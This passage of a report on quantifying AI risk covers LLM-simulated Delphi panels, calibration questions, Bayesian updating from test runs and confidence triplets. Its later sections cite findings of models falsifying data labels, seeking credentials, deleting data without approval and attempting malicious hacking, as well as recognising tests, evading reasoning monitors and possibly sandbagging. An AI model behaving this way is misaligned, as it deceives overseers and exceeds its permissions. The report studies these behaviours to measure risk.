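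Models have made substantial progress towards meeting that condition. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on a troubleshooting test on which virologists averaged 22.1% in their own specialities. It beat 94% of the virologists in direct comparisons. But matching a top team is harder than matching a typical virologist, and carrying out an experiment is harder than answering questions about one.

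A randomised trial by a group called Active Site measured how much language models improved people's laboratory skills. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts of the trial with its results. This time the superforecasters were more accurate than the specialists in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, which suggests that the models had helped less than they expected. Language models can therefore score higher on tests than forecasters expect, even when the best available evidence suggests that they give less practical help than expected.

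The same forecasters also said that if a repeat of the trial found that models made people five times as successful, they would expect an outbreak to be twice as likely. They presumably expected a smaller increase in risk than in success because they thought laboratory skill was only one of the obstacles. That ratio is an untested judgment, but it is much more useful than a general warning that capability and harm differ, because others can dispute the number.

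The forecasts of an outbreak converged after the trial, but the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the results, so some of the agreement may have come from conformity.

### How Scalable Delphi works

A human panel takes weeks or months to run, so analysts rarely run one twice. Scalable Delphi replaces the people with language models. In the cybersecurity version, each of five simulated experts gets a role, such as malware analyst or compliance officer, along with the question and the evidence. Each gives an estimate and explains it. Another model, acting as mediator, summarises the anonymous answers and notes where they disagree, without recommending a number. The simulated experts then revise or confirm their estimates.

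The method's developers reproduced the SaferAI pilot with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in five minutes for $1.69. The larger ransomware study took 11 minutes and cost about $11. At that price, an analyst can reword a question, or add or remove a piece of evidence, and see how the answers change.

Nobody knows the true answers to the questions in those studies, so the developers first tested the method on benchmark results. They hid one AI agent's score on a set of hacking tasks, showed descriptions and scores for other agents to the panel, and asked it to estimate the missing score. They did this for 73 scores from the BountyBench, Cybench and CyberGym benchmarks.

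Estimates from the two frontier models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98, with an average error of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Memorization doesn't seem to explain this accuracy. When the developers asked the models to recall Cybench scores without any context, the errors were 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1. For agents whose results appeared after the models' training data ended, the errors were only 5.3 and 6.7 points.

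The panels' uncertainty ranges were much less reliable than their best estimates, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases. Human experts have the same weakness. It matters more for safety than a small error in the best estimate, because a regulator who wants to know how bad things could be has to rely on the range.

Filling a gap in a table is also a fairly easy task. One simulated expert estimated that an agent using GPT-4o would score about 30%, because two stronger models had scored 60% and 38% and a weaker one had scored 22.5%. No comparable table of results exists for AI catastrophes. The test shows that the models can use relevant evidence when they have it, which is necessary for good judgment about rare harm but far from sufficient.

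### Comparisons with human panels

The two discussion groups in the SaferAI pilot gave estimates that differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates were 5.0 points from those of the more worried group, so they must have been at least 11.6 points from the other group's. Opus 4.1's estimates were even higher, 12.8 points from the more worried group's. Since the experts disagreed with each other, it would be misleading to report that the models agree with them.

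One exercise in the pilot had taken the fastest human team just over two hours, though an expert said it was more tedious than difficult. The human groups estimated the criminals' chance of success at 30% to 39%, and the models estimated it at 51% to 61%. The models may have treated the long solving time as a sign of difficulty.

In the ransomware study, the models followed the human medians closely on probabilities but not on quantities. These are the final medians for the most capable AI the panels considered:

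| Panel | Criminal groups | Attempts per group each year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 |
| Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 |

Multiplying the two columns gives about 8,400 attacks a year for GPT-5.1, 12,000 for the human experts and 157,500 for Opus 4.1. A company would reach very different conclusions depending on which model it used. Murray and colleagues found in their trial that simulated experts often predicted smaller increases in quantities than people did, and expressed less uncertainty. The direction of the error evidently depends on the model, so an analyst can't remove it with a standard correction.

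The written reasons don't show which panel is right. Both models listed the same obstacles to growth, such as law enforcement and a limited number of profitable victims, but GPT-5.1 estimated that the number of groups could nearly triple, and Opus 4.1 that it could rise about eighteenfold.

The developers also reproduced a study in which glaciologists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea. For 2050 with strong warming, the glaciologists' median estimate was 120 millimetres, while both models' estimates were about 65. Adding recent measurements lowered GPT-5.1's estimates by 11% to 28%. This shows that the panel responds to evidence, but the developers don't claim that the estimates changed by the right amount.

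### The ambiguous ransom

The most instructive disagreement came from a badly worded question. The worksheet for the ransomware study listed the share of victims who pay as 30% and their average payment as $550,000. The question was what the average ransom is across all successful attacks. Leaving out the victims who don't pay gives a starting point of $550,000, while including them lowers it to 30% of that, or $165,000.

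The human experts started from $550,000. In each model's panel, four of the five simulated experts started from $165,000, arguably the more literal reading of the question. The developers then reworded the question to cover only victims who pay. The table gives the median first estimates for the least and most capable AI.

| Panel and wording | Least capable AI | Most capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts, original | $550,000 | $750,000 |
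| GPT-5.1, original | $180,000 | $220,000 |
| GPT-5.1, rewritten | $575,000 | $700,000 |
| Opus 4.1, original | $175,000 | $575,000 |
| Opus 4.1, rewritten | $575,000 | $1,000,000 |

The new wording removed the disagreement about the starting point but left a real difference of opinion, partly hidden by the ambiguity, about how much a very capable AI would increase ransoms. If an analyst assumed one reading and the panel assumed the other, the estimated loss would be wrong by a factor of 3.3.

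Feedback between rounds made matters worse for Opus 4.1. Only one simulated expert in its panel had read the question as intended. That expert started at $575,000 but dropped to $275,000 after the mediator reported an average of $254,000 and mentioned that one estimate was much higher. The security engineer who sees a median of 5 and abandons a well-founded 40 makes the same mistake. The corresponding simulated expert in the GPT-5.1 panel kept to its reading and explained that the others had probably factored in the chance of payment.

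The developers found the problem in Opus 4.1's intermediate reasoning. A reader of the model's written reasons would have missed it, because those reasons didn't mention the payment rate. The episode is a good reason to run a language-model panel before a human one, as a cheap way to discover that a question has two meanings.

### How many opinions a simulated panel contains

A panel of five roles played by one model lacks the independence of five separate experts. In the ransomware study, first estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points per question between roles on the same model, and by 4.8 points between models playing the same role. After feedback, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. The narrow final range of a single-model panel is therefore a poor indicator of its accuracy. The developers recommend looking at the spread of first estimates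 and the disagreement between models instead.

Models from different companies can make the same mistake. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 misread the ransom question at the same rate, and they gave the same low figure for the ice sheets. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who learned about a subject separately.

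Adding more models doesn't necessarily help either. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with AI forecasting programs on the same questions. The professionals beat a team of the ten best programs by only 0.26 points per question, well within the range of chance, but beat a team of all 274 programs by 12.08 points.

That near tie shows how much AI forecasting has improved since GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 came out. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. A newer language-model panel might well do better than those in the study.

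The questions in forecasting contests differ from those in a risk estimate. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that one leading comparison favours AI because many of its questions have plenty of data and early answers. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells human forecasts, but few questions about AI catastrophes have those features.

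Questions about risk from AI are also usually conditional, such as how often criminals would succeed if they had a certain model. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, experts thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

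### Calibration questions for AI

Calibration questions could show which people, and which models, deserve more weight on a question about AI. Benchmark scores are the easiest to collect, but a set made only of benchmarks would mostly reward those who expect fast progress. A better set would cover every part of the estimate, from what a model can do to the damage that follows. It might include questions like these, with rough guesses at how long each stays useful:

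| Part of the estimate | Example question | Useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | What will be the best score on a fixed version of a hacking test in two months? | Weeks |
| Behaviour | In 200 interrupted backup tests, how often will the agent's next version falsely report success? | One model version |
| Help to people | In a planned trial, how many people will finish the task with a model, and how many without? | Until a much stronger model appears |
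| Use | What share of work tasks will people do with AI next quarter? | Up to a year |
| Defence | Of 1,000 companies, how many will install a given emergency fix within 30 days? | Up to a year |
| Harm | In what share of next quarter's ransomware attacks will the victim pay? | Up to a year |

Three questions in each row would make 18, slightly more than the 15 that Hanea and Nane recommend. Each should ask for a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, because both people and models do worst at estimating ranges. The tournament showed that one new model can change the answers to every question about ability at once, so no row should dominate.

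The set should include questions about things that may change slowly or not at all, so that an expert who always predicts rapid change loses points on some of them. The tournament's forecasters overestimated carbon capture, and AI Digest's readers overestimated public concern. The analyst should also score the two simple rules of predicting no change and predicting that the current trend will continue. There is little reason to give extra weight to an expert who can't beat them on these questions.

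Randomised trials are especially valuable because they test conditional judgments. A question that begins "if criminals had this model" normally can't be answered unless the condition comes true. A trial observes people with and without the model, so it provides an answer for both cases. Some questions should also have answers below 1%, as questions about rare failures do.

Questions about AI ability go out of date fastest. The best FrontierMath score rose from about 24% to 41% during 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. At that level, nearly everyone would forecast a score close to 100%, so the question would no longer distinguish good judges from poor ones. The METR question was almost out of date before its survey closed. An analyst should write new ability questions for each round and set their deadlines a month or two ahead.

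Another reason to test language models on fresh questions is that a model may learn a published answer in training or find it in a search. The question then tests memory rather than forecasting.

The experts' weights also go out of date. In early forecasts, Todd expected the recent acceleration to fade and misjudged how benchmark scores grow. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports better results since. A weight based on the earlier forecasts would penalise Todd for errors that no longer occur. An analyst assessing a frontier model should recalculate the weights at least with each major release.

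Good scores on all 18 questions would still leave the largest extrapolation untested. An expert who forecasts ransom payments and backup failures well may have no special insight into the probability of an event that would kill a million people.

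## Updating an estimate with test results and stating it as a range

A company can usually test an AI agent before relying on it, and the tests provide evidence about the agent that calibration questions cannot. Suppose a company wants an agent to upgrade its customer database about 20 times a year but worries that an upgrade could destroy data. It first has the agent upgrade several hundred copies of the database. The analyst then has to combine the experts' estimates with the test results.

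### What a run without failures shows

If every upgrade has the same probability *p* of failing and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. By this rule, 300 trials without a failure support a failure rate of no more than about 1 in 100. A limit of 1 in 1,000 requires 3,000 such trials, and a lower limit requires more. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper bound to about 1 in 630.

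Trials that resemble each other provide less evidence than independent ones. Suppose the company runs ten trials on each of 30 databases, and the structure of a database determines whether the agent fails. The 300 trials then provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones, and the bound is about 1 in 10.

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the trials alone can't show that. An expert who has other reasons to expect a low rate can use Bayes' theorem to combine those reasons with the trial results.

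### Two experts and 300 clean trials

A Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe an expert's uncertainty about a failure rate, because updating it requires only addition. An expert with a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution has a mean estimate of *a*/(*a* + *b*), as if they had already seen *a* failures and *b* successes. After *n* trials with *k* failures, the mean becomes

$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}$$

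Suppose one expert's estimate of the failure probability is Beta(0.5, 499.5), with a mean of 0.1%, and another's is Beta(0.5, 49.5), with a mean of 1%. The first estimate counts as much as 500 trials and the second as much as 50.

| Clean trials | First expert | Second expert | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 1.00% | 10 |
| 30 | 0.094% | 0.63% | 6.6 |
| 300 | 0.063% | 0.14% | 2.3 |
| 3,000 | 0.014% | 0.016% | 1.1 |

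After 30 trials, most of the disagreement between the experts remains. After 300, their estimates are much closer, mainly because the second expert's has changed. One failure among the 300 trials would have tripled both estimates, to 0.19% and 0.43%.

The updated estimate depends on how firmly an expert holds the initial estimate, as well as on its value. An expert with a Beta(5, 495) prior also starts at 1%, but would still be at 0.63% after 300 trials without a failure. Recording only best guesses would hide the difference between this expert and the second one.

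### Littlewood and Strigini on ultra-high reliability

In 1993, the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that testing alone cannot establish the extreme reliability that some systems need. In aviation, for example, the limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a system meets this limit would take three billion hours without a failure, or 342 years with 1,000 copies running day and night.

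They also showed that a record without failures is only limited evidence of future reliability. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees a system run for some period without failing should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Anyone who is confident of a billion safe hours after a few thousand hours of testing must therefore have been nearly as confident before the tests.

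Engineers also have other evidence, which may include a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, a record from similar products, or a backup of a different design. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such evidence helps but doubted that it could close such a large gap. For example, a proof doesn't help if the specification is wrong, and separately written programs can fail on the same difficult inputs.

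Littlewood and others later developed a stronger reply, based on the chance that a program has no relevant faults. Suppose proof and inspection justify a 90% probability that it has none, and the program then passes 3,000 trials. If it is faulty, the worst case is a failure rate of roughly 1 in 3,000, which is high enough to matter even though the program could still pass the trials. Even under that assumption, the overall probability of failure per use is about 1 in 76,000, far lower than the trials alone could support. But the result depends heavily on the 90% figure, which did not come from testing.

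Nobody can currently justify such a figure for a large language model. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probabilities with deterministic guarantees, which rule out specified unacceptable events. They call for research into AI that engineers can verify is safe, because today's models are too opaque for such guarantees. A company can still get a guarantee about the system around the model. If the agent cannot reach one copy of the database, the company knows that copy is safe from it without having to predict the agent's behaviour.

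### New versions, different wording and attackers

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials represent real use, which may no longer be true when a new model version is released. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 17 of 10,000. A rate that can fall about 200-fold between versions could also rise. In OpenAI's own simulation of coding work, Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol, although it misbehaved less overall.

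The company can count each trial of the previous version as a fraction of a trial of the new one. If it judges that fraction to be a tenth, 3,000 trials without a failure add only 300 to the experts' totals. The fraction is another expert judgment, and the company should state it.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as a new version. Britain's AISI gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model took malicious actions, such as attacks on open-source software, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In Apollo's test, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs whose prompts explained the harm that bad data would do, which by the 3/*n* rule supports a rate below about 1 in 6,700. With the ordinary prompts, the rate was 1 in 590,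 about 11 times that bound, so the bound can't be applied to them.

Attackers create a different problem because they choose inputs to make the model fail. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts in a test of indirect prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 330 tries. Real attackers also learn from each refusal and can reuse whatever works. For one set of jailbreak tests, OpenAI therefore reports how often the model withstands all of *n* attacks. For a company facing persistent attackers, this is much more useful than the average success rate over single attempts.

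### Models that recognise tests

Even a very large test is weak evidence if the model behaves differently when it recognises it.

To forecast how GPT-6 Astra would behave inside the company, OpenAI had the model continue 54,218 real coding tasks with simulated tools. A monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. It flagged 34 runs at level 3, which includes deleting cloud data without approval, and none at level 4, which is misbehaviour that is part of a broader plan. Under the 3/*n* rule, the rate of level 4 misbehaviour would be below about 1 in 18,000.

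That bound assumes that the monitor misses nothing. If the monitor catches half of the level 4 cases, the bound is 1 in 9,000. The bound also assumes that the model took the simulation for real work, but Astra's reasoning showed signs of test awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Leaving out those runs barely changes the bound, but it is harder to tell how often the model recognised a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. In Apollo's tests, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that, given this and its short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

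The problem has since grown. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released in November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects future versions to be aware of every test unless OpenAI changes course. Mowshowitz also suspects that the model held back on biology tests, because some of its scores fell slightly while one outside evaluator found large improvements. This is a guess, but test awareness could hide a dangerous ability as well as a bad tendency.

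Test awareness can bias an estimate in either direction, so an analyst can't correct for it by always raising the estimate. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed a model's internal signs of test recognition in 2025, it misbehaved more in some cases, though it still behaved at least as well as earlier models. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about how they will be graded respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests could help rank models even where they gave the wrong rate. A model can also mistake real work for a test. AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they overstepped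 their limits.

The analyst can include this doubt in the calculation. Suppose the second expert gives a 20% chance that the agent recognises every trial and never fails in one, so that the trials provide no evidence about real upgrades. Each clean trial raises this probability, because such an agent would always produce a clean run.

| Clean trials | Chance that the trials reveal nothing | Estimate if the expert trusts the trials | Estimate with the doubt included |
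|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 30 | 24% | 0.63% | 0.72% |
| 300 | 40% | 0.14% | 0.49% |
| 3,000 | 66% | 0.016% | 0.67% |

The expert's estimate goes up between 300 and 3,000 clean trials. The assumption is extreme, but it shows why more of the same testing can't remove this doubt. The company would learn more by watching the agent's first real upgrades, with a protected copy of the data ready.

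OpenAI also uses auditor agents, which keep changing a task until the model misbehaves. They have found models fabricating replacement records and using other people's credentials. Such a search can prove that a failure is possible, but it can't measure how often it happens, because the auditor chose the conditions to produce it.

### Lohn's case against a single probability

When the evidence is this uncertain, a single number may hide how much is unknown. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that a probability mixes randomness with ignorance, and that ignorance dominates in AI risk.

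Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The probability of rolling a star could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6, depending on the unseen sides, though you might estimate it at 1/3 because one-third of the sides you have seen have a star. Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief, which is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the 4/6 Plausibility, which is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between them is ignorance, and it shrinks as you see more sides.

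An expert can state all of this as a "confidence triplet" of certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*), which add up to 1. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn calculates the probability as *C*/(*C* + *N*), so different triplets can give the same answer, as [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give 25%. The first expert claims to know everything relevant, while the second has almost no evidence and considers catastrophe 99.7% plausible.

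Triplets might also explain some disagreements. In one study, a "concerned" group put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and a sceptical group at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and differ only in how much evidence they see against it. The groups' stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs did differ, but nobody had asked them the questions needed to check.

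An analyst who only partly trusts an expert can scale down the first two numbers in the triplet and add the difference to the third, ignorance. At 30% reliability, [0.2, 0.8, 0] becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Lohn offers three ways to combine experts' triplets. Dempster's rule multiplies the experts' certainties, discards the part where they contradict each other and rescales the rest. Yager's rule instead counts the contradictory part as ignorance. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. Logarithmic pooling is for experts who have assessed the same evidence, and when no expert reports ignorance, it gives the geometric mean of their odds.

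These choices matter a great deal. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe.

| What the rest of each expert's certainty means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either rule | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Logarithmic pooling | 17.4% | 17.4% |

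Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, which is lower than either expert's figure, because it treats their doubts as two separate pieces of evidence against catastrophe. If both experts had read the same articles, the rule would be counting the same evidence twice.

Lohn concedes that the rules can give strange and conflicting results, that experts have had less practice with Belief than with probability, and that Belief may prove less accurate. The method is mainly meant to communicate risk better. Its formula for turning a triplet into a probability is weak because it leaves out ignorance. After 300 clean upgrades, a company might have no evidence of failure, some evidence against it and a lot of ignorance, say [0, 0.4, 0.6]. The formula then gives a probability of zero, which no number of clean trials can justify. For the die, the answer of 1/3 depends on assuming that the hidden sides resemble the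 visible ones. If each hidden side is equally likely to be a star or blank, the answer is 42%.

Lohn's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the formula, is that policymakers should keep asking for a probability and also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

### The database estimate in other forms

Suppose the company will accept no more than one destructive upgrade in 1,000, or 0.1%. Ignoring test awareness, the two experts' estimates after 300 clean trials are on opposite sides of that limit.

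| Form of the estimate | Result | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Single average | 0.10% | Depends on the weights |
| Interval between the two means | 0.06% to 0.14% | Undecided |
| Order-of-magnitude bands | 0.01–0.1% and 0.1–1% | Undecided |
| Highest rate the trials allow | 1% | Not shown |
| Worst outcome | Database and backups lost | Doesn't use the limit |

The equal-weight average is 0.103%, just over the limit. But a run without failures was about twice as likely if the first expert was right as if the second was. Giving the first expert about twice the weight lowers the average to 0.088%, just under the limit. A report that gave only one of these averages would not show that meeting the limit depends on how the experts are weighted.

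The interval shows that the experts disagree about the decision, but not how unsure each of them is. The second expert's 95th percentile is still 0.55%, so a cautious company should ask for that figure too.

Bands suit estimates that are accurate only to within a factor of ten. Britain's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues give as an example, places risks on a grid of likelihood and impact categories. Like FMEA ratings, bands cause problems at their boundaries. The experts' estimates fall into different bands although they differ by only a factor of 2.3, while 0.11% and 0.9% would fall into the same band although they differ by a factor of about eight. Bands are also awkward to calculate with, since multiplying the probabilities of three steps, each known only to within a factor of ten, gives an answer known only to within a factor of 1,000.

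Under worst-case analysis, a company that would go bankrupt if it lost its database and backups should keep a copy that the agent can't reach, whatever the agent's failure rate. This conclusion still holds if the model is updated or can recognise tests. But worst-case analysis doesn't establish when to stop adding precautions, because a fire could destroy the protected copy and a human administrator could delete it. To choose between the agent and the administrator, the company has to compare how often each would fail.

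### Numbers implied by decisions

Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates can't support real trade-offs. Suppose the protected copy costs $20,000 a year and would prevent a loss of $2 million. On cost alone, it is worth buying if the chance of that loss is above 1% a year. Over 20 upgrades, the experts' estimates come to about 1.2% and 2.7%, so both favour buying it. The interval is therefore narrow enough to decide this purchase, even though it was too wide to show whether the risk met the 0.1% limit.

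A manager who says the risk can't be quantified, and doesn't buy the copy, has acted as if the chance were below 1%. Because the manager never states that number, colleagues don't get the chance to challenge it. A regulator who permits or bans a model because nobody knows how dangerous it is has likewise treated the risk as acceptable or unacceptable. The implied number isn't always what the person believes, because a manager may have no budget, and a regulator may be following a law that gives no weight to cost.

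An expert who is unwilling to estimate the probability of failure may still be able to say whether it is above or below a break-even point. For the protected copy, the analyst only has to ask whether losing the data in a given year is more or less likely than drawing one of ten marked coupons from a basket of 1,000.
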